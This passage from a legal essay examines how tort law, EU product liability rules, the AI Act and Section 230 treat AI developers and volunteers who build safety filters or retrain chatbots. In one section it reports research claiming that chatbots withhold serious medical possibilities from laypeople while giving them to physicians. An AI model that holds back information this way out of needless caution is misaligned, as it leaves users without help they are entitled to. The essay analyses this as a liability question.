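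Plaintiffs can also argue that OpenAI assumed a duty by starting to monitor. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists "negligent undertaking" separately from its product liability and ordinary negligence claims. The theory seems weak for the victims in Tumbler Ridge, because banning the account probably did not put them in more danger than leaving it open would have, and they can't have relied on monitoring they didn't know about. It would be stronger if a company advertised that it alerts parents when a child is in crisis, and a mother stopped checking her son's phone as a result.

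Whether courts should create a duty to warn depends largely on how many false alarms it would produce. Suppose a company's reviewers see 5,000 accounts a year that describe gun violence, and 5 of these users would go on to attack someone. Reporting every account would send the police 1,000 names for each attacker, and officers would visit many people who had only written a short story. If the reviewers can narrow the list to 100 accounts that include 4 of the attackers, the police would get 25 names for each attacker, which they may find useful.

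A court might therefore limit the duty to users whom a reviewer had judged dangerous. This would spare the police most false alarms, but a company could avoid the duty by employing no reviewers. Extending the duty to dangers the company should have noticed would prevent this, but it would also lead to more reports about harmless people.

### Whether liability discourages companies from looking

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) argues that liability discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. The article mostly defends negligence as the best of the available liability rules for advanced models. But society has to rely heavily on developers to discover the dangers of their own models, because the risks are new and poorly understood. If a discovery makes a developer easier to sue, liability weakens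 the investigation that everyone else depends on. Ramakrishnan calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse" and wants regulation under which officials or neutral outside experts check that developers look for risks properly.

The standard reply is that failing to test can be negligent. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for an insulation worker exposed to asbestos dust for decades. The court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they must test their products. Under this rule, a developer gains nothing by being ignorant of a danger that a careful developer would have known about.

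How well the reply works depends on how often courts hold developers liable for choosing not to look for flaws. Suppose a developer suspects that its chatbot has a flaw. The chance that the flaw exists is 50%, and if it does, it will injure 10 people, causing $1 million in harm to each. A $500,000 test would reveal the flaw, and fixing it would cost $4 million. If the developer finds the flaw and leaves it in place, the victims have a 90% chance of winning in court. If it never tests, their chance depends on how readily courts treat the lack of testing as negligence.

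| What the developer does | Expected cost if untested developers lose 20% of the time | Expected cost if they lose 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Does not test | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Tests, and fixes any flaw | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Tests, and leaves any flaw in place | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |

Testing and fixing is better for society in both columns, because it costs $2.5 million on average and prevents $5 million in harm. The developer will do it only if the victims of an untested chatbot win at least half the time.

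Plaintiffs may well win less often when nobody ran the test, because they have to show that a reasonable test would have found the flaw. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a California appeals court refused to recognize a separate claim that a maker of breast implants should have done long-term testing, because nobody knew what the tests would have shown. The problem is smaller for an AI model that still exists, since the plaintiff's expert can run the missing test years later and show that the flaw was there. The developer may still answer that nobody would have thought to look for it at the time.

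Another of Ramakrishnan's proposals might reduce what a developer gains from having no records. Under it, when a model behaves much as a human criminal would, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people can legitimately expect, the victim could reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The developer would still have some reason to avoid records, because a jury that sees that the company ignored a warning is more likely to find against it and to award punitive damages.

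OpenAI's conduct so far only partly fits Ramakrishnan's prediction about incentives. In November 2026, while dozens of claims over its monitoring were pending, the company agreed to let four outside groups assess its systems. Liability has evidently not stopped it from looking for problems. The fear of lawsuits may have more effect on the tests that nobody outside a company expects it to run, and on what it writes down about the results. Outsiders would find these effects very hard to observe.

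Companies are probably easier to deter from publishing test results than from testing. An internal test helps a company fix its product, and a plaintiff will see the results only if she sues and asks for the right documents. If the company publishes them, every potential plaintiff can learn what to ask for.

### What Rule 407 protects

American evidence law already has one answer to this problem. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff cannot use a safety measure the defendant took after an injury to prove negligence, a defect in the product or the need for a warning. If a shopkeeper installs a handrail after a customer falls on the stairs, the customer cannot use the handrail to prove that the stairs were unsafe. Without the rule, the shopkeeper might leave the stairs as they were until the case ended, and someone else might fall.

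Rule 407 covers only changes made after the plaintiff's own injury. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, five months after Adam Raine died. In a federal trial over his death, the rule would stop his parents from using the controls to prove fault, but it would not stop the family of a child who died the following January. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, the plaintiffs say that updates in the fall of 2025 made it easier for the shooter to get violent content. OpenAI disputes this, but the rule doesn't cover the updates either way, because OpenAI made them before the attack. A developer that updates its model every few weeks and faces a steady series of claims gets much less protection from the rule than a shopkeeper who has one accident.

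Courts can admit even a later fix as evidence for other purposes. If OpenAI argued at trial that it had no practical way to alert parents, the plaintiffs could use the parental controls to prove that it had one. They might also use the controls to contradict a witness who said the earlier version was as safe as possible. A defendant can usually prevent the first use by conceding that the fix was feasible and arguing only that reasonable care did not require it.

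The rule generally protects fixes but not investigations, which is its most important gap for AI safety. Tests run before the injury fall outside the rule, as Ford's crash tests would have, and tests run afterwards often do too. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), a federal appeals court allowed evidence of the manufacturer's post-crash stress test, reasoning that the remedial measure is the repair and not the test that leads to it. If an AI developer responds to a suicide by studying thousands of similar conversations and then adding a filter, the rule can therefore protect the filter but perhaps not the study.

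Companies can get some of this protection by having their lawyers commission the study. Attorney-client privilege and a related rule for material prepared for litigation may keep the report, but not the underlying facts, out of court. This works only if the company keeps the report fairly private, so other developers learn nothing from it.

California's state courts follow a narrower rule than Rule 407. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the state's rule does not apply to strict product liability, reasoning that a company selling thousands of dangerous products would fix them anyway to avoid thousands of suits. The Raines sued in a California state court and pleaded strict liability, so they may be able to use evidence of later fixes that Rule 407 would exclude in federal court.

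Outside helpers can also unintentionally supply evidence against a developer. Federal courts generally apply Rule 407 only to measures the defendant took, so if the volunteer group publishes its filter after a user of the companion chatbot has died, the family can use the filter as evidence that a safer design was possible. Publishing the filter doesn't make the group liable, but it may make developers less eager to cooperate with it.

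### When caution itself is the alleged wrong

So far, the risk for developers has come from noticing a problem and doing too little about it. Gringras argues in *Defensive AI* that developers also create liability by training chatbots to be too cautious. In his example, a woman tells a chatbot that she has persistent headaches, worsening peripheral vision and unexplained weight loss. It answers that headaches are common and screens strain the eyes, and suggests seeing a doctor if the symptoms continue. When a physician describes the same symptoms, the chatbot raises the possibility of a pituitary tumor and recommends an urgent scan.

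Gringras bases this on IatroBench, his own study of six leading AI models. He registered the design before collecting the results, which makes it harder to pick a favorable analysis afterwards. He reports that the models held back critical information from people who presented themselves as laypeople but gave it freely to those who presented themselves as physicians.

His main legal claim, under section 323, is that a soothing, incomplete answer increases the risk to a patient by making her less likely to see a doctor. He also claims defective design, which usually requires a plaintiff to show that the manufacturer could have built something safer. Proving that can take expensive experts, but here the safer design already exists, because the same chatbot gives physicians the fuller answer. In Garcia's suit against Character.AI, the judge treated a chatbot as a product and let design claims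 go ahead.

Gringras also thinks these cases would be easier to prove than ordinary disputes over what a doctor told a patient, because the transcript records every word and an expert can pose as a physician and ask the same model the same question to see what it left out of the original answer. This may be optimistic, since developers retire old models and a model can give different answers to the same question on different days.

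I think the design claim is stronger, because the section 323 claim depends on what the patient would have done without the chatbot.

 

Suppose 1,000 people with serious symptoms consult an AI model. If it refused to answer, 600 would see a doctor within a month. If a vague answer reduced that number to 550, it would make 50 people worse off, and they might have a claim. But a vague answer that ends with advice to see a doctor might raise the number to 650. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, the model would then not have increased their risk on average, even if a full answer would have sent 800 people to a doctor. IatroBench measured what models write, but testing this argument requires evidence about what patients do next.

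The chatbot also may not have identified the tumor and then suppressed it. Its answer to a physician shows that it can name the tumor, but it may not have reached the same conclusion for the worried layperson, because a question from a physician itself suggests that the case may be serious. The developer could add that reasonable care differs between the two audiences, since a physician can examine the patient and recognize a wrong answer. Drug companies similarly give doctors much more technical information than they give patients.

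Gringras expects critics to say that his theory would make search engines and encyclopedias liable for every medical fact they omit. He replies that a helper's duty covers only what the helper undertook to do, and that a personal assessment addressed to "you" goes much further than a list of links. This limit is reasonable, but it also lets developers reduce their duty by having a chatbot say it offers only general information and write its answers accordingly. The developer's cheapest response to the theory might therefore be to make the answers more impersonal or to stop answering medical questions, which could leave patients with less information than they have now.

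## When changing a model makes the helper its manufacturer

The volunteer group could also protect the companion chatbot's users by changing the model itself. It might retrain the open weights (the numbers that determine the model's behavior) on thousands of good replies to people in crisis and publish the result for free. A company could then build a paid companion app on the retrained model. The separate filter, the retrained model and the app might all prevent the same harms, but product liability law can treat them differently because someone who changes a product enough may legally become its manufacturer.

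A manufacturer is often liable for the whole product, even if it was careful. Treating someone who changes a product as its manufacturer makes sense when a garage fits a car with an engine too powerful for its brakes, since the carmaker should not have to pay for a resulting crash. It less clearly makes sense when the change is meant to make the product safer.

### Software as a product in Europe

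The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, lists software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. A business that supplies a defective product is strictly liable for deaths, injuries and damage to private property or data. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

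Companies that sell safety tools face an additional problem, because when a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", courts must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. The law, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), gives the example of a smoke alarm in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front. If a company sold the self-harm filter, the 40 people it fails to protect might therefore have strict liability claims, whereas most of them would probably have no claim in the United States. The company could reply that nobody is entitled to expect a filter to catch every case. But under the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and the directive does not let a company limit its liability to injured people by contract. Warning users that the filter misses 40% of serious cases would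 probably help the company less in Europe than in the United States.

The directive's exclusion for noncommercial open-source software puts the volunteers in a much better position. According to the recitals, posting such software on an open repository is not commercial in itself, and nonprofit groups normally fall outside the rules. The exclusion should cover both the free filter and the free retrained model.

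However, the group could lose this protection while trying to improve safety. Under the recitals, software counts as commercial if people get it in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Suppose the group gives the filter only to adopters who send back the conversations it interrupts, so that the group can learn why the filter wrongly reassures people. A court would have to decide whether fewer wrong reassurances count as better "security". If they do not, collecting the data it needs to prevent injuries would expose the group to strict liability.

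Restrictive licenses create a similar risk. The recitals describe open-source licenses as allowing anyone to run the software, so a group that forbids people to use its retrained model with children might not qualify for the exemption. The European Commission (2025) considers a similar exemption in the AI Act unavailable when a license restricts how people use a model. It is also uncertain how courts will classify a file of model weights. The directive covers AI systems but not mere information, and weights do nothing until other software runs them.

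### Who pays after a substantial modification

Under the directive, a person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as its manufacturer. The definition of "substantial" comes first from product safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
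- It makes the product dangerous in a different or additional way, or makes an existing danger worse.

Suppose the company does the retraining itself and sells the result. It has changed the chatbot's performance, and the new replies harm 5 people a year, which is evidence of a new hazard. People who publish open weights expect others to retrain them, so the company could argue that the developer foresaw the change. But expecting retraining in general is different from assessing what this retraining would do.

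The company has a defense if it can prove that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This works well for separate filters. If the chatbot tells a user to combine two dangerous drugs, a company that only added a self-harm filter can show that the advice came from the original model. A company that retrained the model will find this harder, because retraining can change weights throughout the model and affect answers on unrelated subjects. It could keep a copy of the original and ask both versions the same question. If both give the same dangerous advice, the flaw probably predates the retraining, although a court might still decide that the retraining affected the relevant "part".

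If the volunteers retrain the model, the company that builds it into an app is liable for the model's defects, and the volunteers are not. This division is reasonable because the company has revenue and can buy insurance. The drawback is that the company may choose the original, more dangerous model instead.

For example, suppose courts find the chatbot defective in every case of serious harm. With the original model, the company owes $100 million a year for 100 harms, but recovers 80% of it from the developer and pays $20 million. With the retrained model there are only 45 harms, but the developer blames the retraining and pays nothing. The volunteers are exempt, so the company pays the full $45 million. It would prefer the retrained model only if it expected to recover less than 55% of what it owed with the original. In practice the company might pay less than $45 million, since it could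 try to prove that 40 of the 45 harms result from flaws in the original model.

Modifying an old product can also bring it under the new rules. A chatbot that reached the European market in 2025 stays under the previous directive, but a substantially modified version counts as a new product. Injured people normally have ten years to sue, and that period restarts when the modified version becomes available.

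A directive takes effect through national laws, which the 27 member states have to bring into force by December 9, 2026. If a country is late, people injured there generally can't rely on the directive in a suit against a private company. The national laws should be nearly identical, because the directive forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient. The main exception concerns defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Manufacturers normally aren't liable for these, but a country may keep older rules that hold them liable or introduce new ones for specific types of product. A company selling a new kind of filter might therefore have this defense in only some countries.

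### When the AI Act makes a modifier the provider

The AI Act mainly creates duties that regulators enforce, but it can also affect compensation. Under the directive, courts presume a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, though the defendant can rebut that presumption.

The AI Act places many of its strictest duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that under Article 25, a third party becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or repurposes another system in a way that makes it high-risk. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the Act's requirements.

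The Act defines a modification as substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. Suppose a retailer finds that its screening software unfairly rejects older applicants and retrains it to correct this. The retraining could affect compliance because it changes how accurate the software is for different groups. Schnurr also lists new guardrails and reconfigured filters among the changes that may alter a system's risk profile. The original provider could make such improvements easier by covering them in its first assessment, but its customers would get most of the benefit of that extra work.

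A companion chatbot is probably not high-risk, so neither the filter nor the retraining would trigger Article 25. That might change if a manufacturer put the chatbot and its filter in a talking toy. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance counts detecting harmful situations and supervising another system as safety functions. Under that guidance, the filter could be a safety component, which would make it high-risk if EU law required an outside body to assess the toy.

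These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for safety components. Mayer Brown reports that the amendment also lets companies process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That would help the retailer find the problem, but fixing it might still make the retailer a provider. As of June 2026, the Commission was still working on its guidelines on substantial modification.

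The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies such a model counts as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. A rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original model's figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for most models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk.

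Safety retraining normally uses far less computing power than the threshold. Suppose the developer trained the companion model on 15 trillion words, and the group retrains it on 50 million words of conversation. For a given model, the computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so the group would need about 100,000 times as much text to reach the threshold. Anyone who did reach it would have to document only the modification. If the model posed systemic risk, heavier duties would apply.

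In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional cases. It adds that its guidelines are not legally binding and apply only to the AI Act. A company that uses very little computing power to retrain a model may therefore avoid the Act's duties for model providers and still be a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive.

### Altered products and components in American law

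Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* makes a seller strictly liable only if the product reaches the user without substantial change. A developer could therefore argue that someone else's retraining ended its responsibility for the model. Many courts reject this defense when the manufacturer should have expected the change, which is a serious problem for a developer that publishes its weights so that people can alter them. A business that rebuilds a product and sells it can also be liable as a manufacturer.

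Section 402A covers only people in the business of selling such products, so the volunteers would probably face only negligence claims, whether they published a filter or a retrained model. This limit would not protect the company selling the app.

The filter might also count as a component of the chatbot. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, a component supplier is liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into a product and the integration made that product defective. A filter company that never deals with its customers' engineers can more easily avoid the second kind of claim. If its staff spend a month adjusting the filter to a particular chatbot, they may reduce the number of people it wrongly reassures, but they also give a plaintiff evidence of participation. The withdrawal of companies that made materials for medical implants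 suggests that even a fairly protective rule may not keep suppliers in a market.

Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that original manufacturers can also be liable for dangers that other people add. Sharkey relies on *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that manufacturers could have a duty to warn even though they had sold their turbines and other machinery without the asbestos parts that later made people ill. But the decision concerned maritime law and equipment that required a dangerous part. The companion chatbot runs without the volunteers' filter, so the decision probably would not require its developer to warn people about the filter's flaws.

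Strict liability also depends on whether AI software is a product, which is unsettled. Courts have traditionally separated products from services, but Sharkey would ask whether the technology exposes society to grave and widespread harm. A chatbot with millions of users would meet that test more easily than a filter with three adopters.

In May 2025, the federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* treated the Character.AI app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also allowed a claim against Google as a component manufacturer, based on allegations that Google had helped integrate its technology into the app. Her ruling only let the case proceed, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so it gives other courts limited guidance.

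Design and ideas are hard to separate in a retrained model. A missing age check is clearly design, but the retraining changes what the chatbot tells a person in crisis, so the company selling the app could argue that a complaint about those replies concerns expression. A filter that ends conversations would be easier to classify as design.

Liability also depends on the type of defect. Sharkey explains that most American courts judge a design by weighing its benefits against its risks, but hold a manufacturer liable for a manufacturing defect, such as a crack in one bottle, however careful it was. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* for classifying inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. If courts agreed, a company that retrained a model on flawed examples would owe $5 million a year for the 5 new harms, even if it had checked the data carefully. A company selling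 a filter with hand-written rules might cause the same injuries but successfully defend its design.

### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle whether AI software is a product. The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate on September 29, 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers and deployers. In August 2026, the bill tracker PolicyRisk still listed the act as "introduced." It will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

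Under the bill, a deployer that substantially modifies an AI system can be liable as a developer. A modification is substantial if the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it and it changes the system's purpose, function, design or intended use. The bill lacks the directive's defense for parts the modification did not change. A hospital that retrained a chatbot to handle crises better might therefore face claims over the chatbot's drug advice too, though a plaintiff would still have to prove a defect or a lack of care.

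The volunteers might be worse off under the bill. It defines an AI system so broadly that the filter would probably count as one, which would make the group its developer. The bill does not exempt free or noncommercial software, and it covers financial losses and some emotional distress that ordinary negligence law often excludes. It would also apply to harm from before it became law, so the group could not avoid every claim by withdrawing the filter on the day the bill passed.

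The table shows the most likely classification of each act in the companion chatbot example.

| Rule | Free filter | Free retrained model | Paid app using the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Exempt, unless a court considers the supply commercial | Exempt, if the license and the weights qualify as open source | Company is the manufacturer |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Group is not a provider | Group is not a provider | Company is a provider only if the app's use is high-risk |
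| AI Act, general-purpose models | Group is not a provider | Group is not a provider below the compute threshold | Company is not the model's provider below the threshold |
| Current U.S. product law | Probably negligence only | Probably negligence only | Probably strict liability, if the court treats the app as a product |
| AI LEAD Act, if passed | Group is probably a developer | Group is probably a developer | Company is a developer |

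### Whether the rules favor safer changes

Most of these rules depend little on whether a change makes the product safer. Schnurr describes the AI Act's definition of substantial modification as direction-neutral because it can cover a change that takes a system out of the high-risk category. The compute threshold measures only the size of the change. Someone could remove the companion model's safety training with as little computing power as the group uses to improve it, and both changes would fall far below the one-third threshold. The Commission's broader test might apply to the person who removed the safeguards, but its wording covers any significant change in systemic risk, including a reduction.

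The Product Liability Directive comes closer to making the distinction. Where its definition applies, a change that only lowers the level of risk is not substantial. But a change that creates a new hazard can be substantial even if it removes a much larger one, and a company cannot offset the 5 harms its change causes with the 60 it prevents. The recitals are broader still. Under them, any change to a product's "risk profile" would count as substantial when product safety law has no criteria of its own.

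American design-defect law allows courts to weigh a product's benefits against its risks. A filter that prevents 60 harms and causes 5 should do well under this test, unless the plaintiff can point to a better design. However, courts make this comparison only after deciding that the defendant is a manufacturer, and often only at trial. By then, a small company may have spent more on lawyers than it earned from the filter.

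The AI LEAD Act is the only one of these measures with an explicit exception for safer changes. Its definition of substantial modification excludes any change that "solely reduces or mitigates a new or additional risk". A bank that made its AI agent wait for an employee's approval before moving money would have a good claim to this exception, because the delay is unlikely to injure anyone. A deployer that retrained the companion model would have a weaker claim, because the retraining also causes 5 new harms and so does not "solely" reduce risk. Even retraining that caused no new harms might fall outside the exception, because the original chatbot already led to 100 serious harms a year and a court could decide that this risk was not "new or additional".

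## What Good Samaritan laws, volunteer immunity and Section 230 already protect

American legislatures have several times written exceptions to ordinary liability rules after concluding that the rules discouraged people from helping. Someone who makes an AI system safer might rely on a state Good Samaritan law, the federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997, or Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. A Good Samaritan law would probably not protect the group that publishes the self-harm filter. The Volunteer Protection Act could protect the group's members but not the group itself. Section 230 could protect both, but perhaps only against some of the likely suits.

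### Good Samaritan laws

Every state has a Good Samaritan law, which protects people who help in an emergency from suits for ordinary negligence. The helper must usually act in good faith and without pay, and most of these laws do not cover gross negligence, meaning carelessness far beyond an ordinary lapse.

A California case shows how much a Good Samaritan law's protection can depend on its wording. In 2004, a car carrying Alexandra Van Horn hit a light pole at about 45 miles per hour. Lisa Torti, who was in another car, pulled her out. Torti testified that she had seen smoke and liquid and feared the car would blow up. Other witnesses saw no smoke, and Van Horn said that Torti had yanked her out "like a rag doll." Van Horn was permanently paralyzed and sued Torti, alleging that the rescue had damaged her spinal cord.

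California's statute protected anyone who, in good faith and without pay, "renders emergency care at the scene of an emergency." In *Van Horn v. Watson* (2008), four of the seven justices of the Supreme Court of California took this to mean emergency medical care. The defendant, Torti, had moved Van Horn but had not treated her, so she had no immunity. The majority pointed out that the statute sits among laws on emergency medical services, and that in 1977 legislators had deleted a clause protecting people who transport the injured. They also thought a broad reading would largely abolish the assumption-of-duty rule. Justice Baxter, dissenting, found it absurd that a passerby could be sued for injuring someone while carrying her out of a burning building, but not for botching CPR on the sidewalk.

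The following year, the California Legislature's *CA AB83* widened the statute to cover "medical or nonmedical" help, but removed protection for ordinary citizens who are grossly negligent. Torti had to wait four years to learn what two words in the statute meant, and the amendment came too late for her because it applied only to suits filed after it took effect, according to the California Legislature's *Bill Analysis* (2009).

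California's statute on boating accidents is broader than this one. It protects anyone who provides or arranges salvage, towing, medical treatment or other assistance at the scene. The search-and-rescue statute is much narrower, protecting only people with first-aid training whom the authorities have asked to help. An untrained bystander could rely on the boating statute when helping after a collision at sea, but not on the search-and-rescue statute when searching for a lost hiker.

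The volunteer group meets some conditions of the amended general statute, since it acts in good faith and nobody pays it. The condition that help be given at the "scene of an emergency" is harder to meet. The California Attorney General (2022) interprets this as a place where someone needs immediate medical attention, or where emergency medical staff or a public safety agency see a potential need for it. Under this interpretation, a threat to someone's health is not enough. A user who tells a chatbot that she may kill herself next week is in serious danger, but she does not yet need immediate medical attention. The filter does the most good at that point, before there is an emergency in the legal sense.

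The group would have a better argument if the user had already taken an overdose, because the filter would be responding to a medical emergency. But a court would still have to accept that volunteers "render" care to someone they have never heard of through code they wrote months earlier. Courts have been fairly generous to helpers who are present. Severson, a California law firm, describes a ruling for a Costco employee who responded to a fist fight at one of the company's gas stations and reasonably perceived that one of the fighters needed immediate medical attention or soon might. A volunteer who read a chat live and called an ambulance could make a similar argument.

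Torti had seconds to decide, while the volunteers who wrote the filter had months to test it, which is a good reason to treat them less leniently. However, California sometimes protects help that people prepare in advance. The section just before the one in Torti's case protects organizations that sponsor or supervise training in emergency medical services, or certify the trainees, from claims over those programs. Like the volunteer group, a charity that teaches CPR prepares help for strangers it will never meet. But the immunity covers only medical training, so a court could not extend it to software.

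### The Volunteer Protection Act

The Volunteer Protection Act does not require an emergency, which makes it more useful to people who write software. Congress passed it after finding that the risk of lawsuits deterred volunteers. Under the U.S. Code's *Volunteer Protection* (2020), volunteers are generally not liable for harm they cause while carrying out their responsibilities for a nonprofit organization or a government body, provided they hold any license the work requires. The immunity does not cover gross negligence, recklessness, willful or criminal misconduct, or flagrant indifference to other people's safety. It also excludes most vehicle accidents.

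A volunteer may receive reimbursement for reasonable expenses, but no more than $500 a year in pay or anything of value in place of pay. Many open-source programmers could exceed this limit without noticing. A programmer who receives $50 a month through a sponsorship page gets $600 a year. She might argue that the money only reimburses her for renting servers, but she would need the receipts. It is less clear whether an engineer qualifies if her employer lets her work on the filter during office hours, because the act does not specify whether pay from someone other than the nonprofit counts.

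The act also leaves out many of the people who evaluate AI models. METR is a nonprofit, but its employees earn salaries. A person who tests a chatbot for free at a commercial developer's request is not working for a nonprofit.

The immunity is valuable to those who qualify because it personally protects the engineer who wrote the faulty code, which incorporation does not. Under the act, she would owe nothing for ordinary carelessness, whether the filter caused the plaintiff's injury or failed to prevent it. Even if she had been grossly negligent, she would pay only her own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If a jury set those damages at $600,000 and held her 20% responsible, she would owe $120,000.

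The act expressly leaves the organization's liability unchanged, so the organization would still face an expected $1.5 million a year from the 5 suits over injuries the filter causes. Plaintiffs could also keep the engineer in the case by alleging gross negligence, which a judge often cannot rule out before seeing the evidence.

This division may still persuade volunteers to publish. If the group has $3,000 in the bank and its members are immune, they risk little beyond the group itself. The people the filter injures bear the loss, since they might win a $1 million judgment and collect only $3,000. States may reduce this problem by limiting the immunity to volunteers whose organization has insurance or another secure way to pay. A state can also opt out of the act for suits in its own courts in which every party is a citizen of that state.

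Volunteers on an unincorporated open-source project have a weaker claim to protection. The act covers any not-for-profit organization that exists for public benefit and operates mainly for purposes such as education, welfare or health. It does not mention incorporation, and preventing self-harm is clearly a health purpose. But an engineer who posts a self-harm filter on her own page and accepts occasional corrections from strangers may not belong to an "organization". If she does, she must show that writing the code was among her responsibilities there, which is difficult if nobody assigned her any.

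In some states, the law also does not fully separate an unincorporated group from its members, so a plaintiff might argue that suing the members amounts to suing the organization, which has no immunity. The group could avoid most of these arguments by setting up a nonprofit corporation and recording who is responsible for what, which takes much less paperwork than defending a lawsuit.

### How Congress protected people who filter the internet

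Section 230(c)(2) is the closest existing American law to a safe harbor for AI filters, because Congress wrote it to protect people who block harmful material online. It also arose from a problem much like the volunteer group's.

In 1991, a federal court in New York held that CompuServe, an early online service, was not responsible for other people's material that it carried but didn't review. Four years later, a New York state court ruled on a suit that Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, had brought against CompuServe's rival Prodigy over defamatory posts. The court held that by choosing to moderate its message boards, Prodigy had exercised editorial control and so taken on more liability than services that left their boards alone. Under this rule, as the Ninth Circuit described it in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), a service that started to filter became responsible for whatever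 it missed, even material it didn't know about. The assumption-of-duty rule could similarly make the volunteer group liable for the 40 harms its filter misses, but only if the group was careless.

Representative Chris Cox warned that such liability was deterring companies from supplying filters that parents could use to block pornography. Congress responded in February 1996 with Section 230. *Rebooting Internet Immunity* (2023) explains that lawmakers tried to eliminate the legal risk of removing material, but did not order anyone to remove it.

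Section 230, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, contains several immunities. Subsection (c)(1) provides that nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Subsection (c)(2)(A) protects a service that in good faith restricts access to objectionable material. Subsection (c)(2)(B) protects a provider or user of an online service who gives other people "the technical means to restrict access" to such material.

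Courts have read subsection (c)(1) so broadly that paragraph (A) can seem unnecessary, as *An Interpretive Framework for Narrower Immunity Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (2023) observes. Paragraph (B) has a clearer separate purpose because it protects companies that make filters but don't host posts.

### Which filters paragraph (B) covers

The leading case is *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Zango gave people free videos, games and music if they installed software that showed them ads. Kaspersky's security software classified Zango's programs as malicious and blocked them. Zango sued, claiming that Kaspersky's customers could not override the block, but the court held that Kaspersky was immune regardless.

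Under this decision, a filter maker qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- It supplies software or tools that filter, screen, allow or disallow content.
- It gives multiple users access to a computer server.
- It or its users consider the blocked material objectionable.

Kaspersky met the server condition because its customers downloaded updates from its servers. The court accepted that a company supplying the same updates on CDs would not be protected. Paragraph (B), unlike paragraph (A), does not mention good faith, and Zango raised the issue too late for the court to decide it. Judge Fisher agreed with the result but worried that a company could use the immunity to block its competitors secretly. For instance, a web browser might hide search results that criticized its maker.

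Ten years later, the same court heard a similar case. Malwarebytes and Enigma both sold security software, and for eight years neither had flagged the other's products. In late 2016, Malwarebytes changed its criteria to include programs that users did not seem to like, and began blocking Enigma's two most popular programs. Enigma sued, alleging that the real aim was to take its customers. The Ninth Circuit ruled two to one that the immunity does not cover blocking a competitor for anticompetitive reasons, and let the suit continue. Judge Rawlinson objected that Congress had written no such exception. ESET (2020), another security company, told the U.S. Supreme Court that the decision would deter companies from developing robust filters.

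The exception for anticompetitive blocking is unlikely to apply to the volunteer group, since it sells nothing. A chatbot company could have more trouble if it published a free filter that blocked rivals' answers more often than the company's own. The rest of the decision helps developers of AI filters. The court refused to limit "otherwise objectionable" to sexual or violent material, and thought Congress had probably meant to include kinds of unwanted content it could not foresee in the 1990s.

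Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to release a browser extension that would let Facebook users unfollow all their friends, groups and pages at once. According to the Knight Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, he held it back because Meta had threatened the British developer of a similar tool. In May 2024 he asked a federal court to declare that paragraph (B) would make him immune if he released it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported him, arguing that paragraph (B) encourages a wide range of tools that give users more control.

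Judge Corley dismissed the suit that November because Zuckerman had not yet built the extension. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Beats Immunity Suit From Maker of Facebook ‘Unfollow’ Tool* quotes her finding that the injury he feared was "too contingent upon uncertain events." Federal courts do not advise people on whether a project is worth the investment, and Goldman points out in *Attempt to Weaponize Section 230(c)(2)(B) Fails on Ripeness Grounds* that she did not decide the immunity question. The volunteer group could finish its filter before asking a court about immunity, but it might still have to persuade the court that somebody was likely to sue.

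### Whether the self-harm filter qualifies

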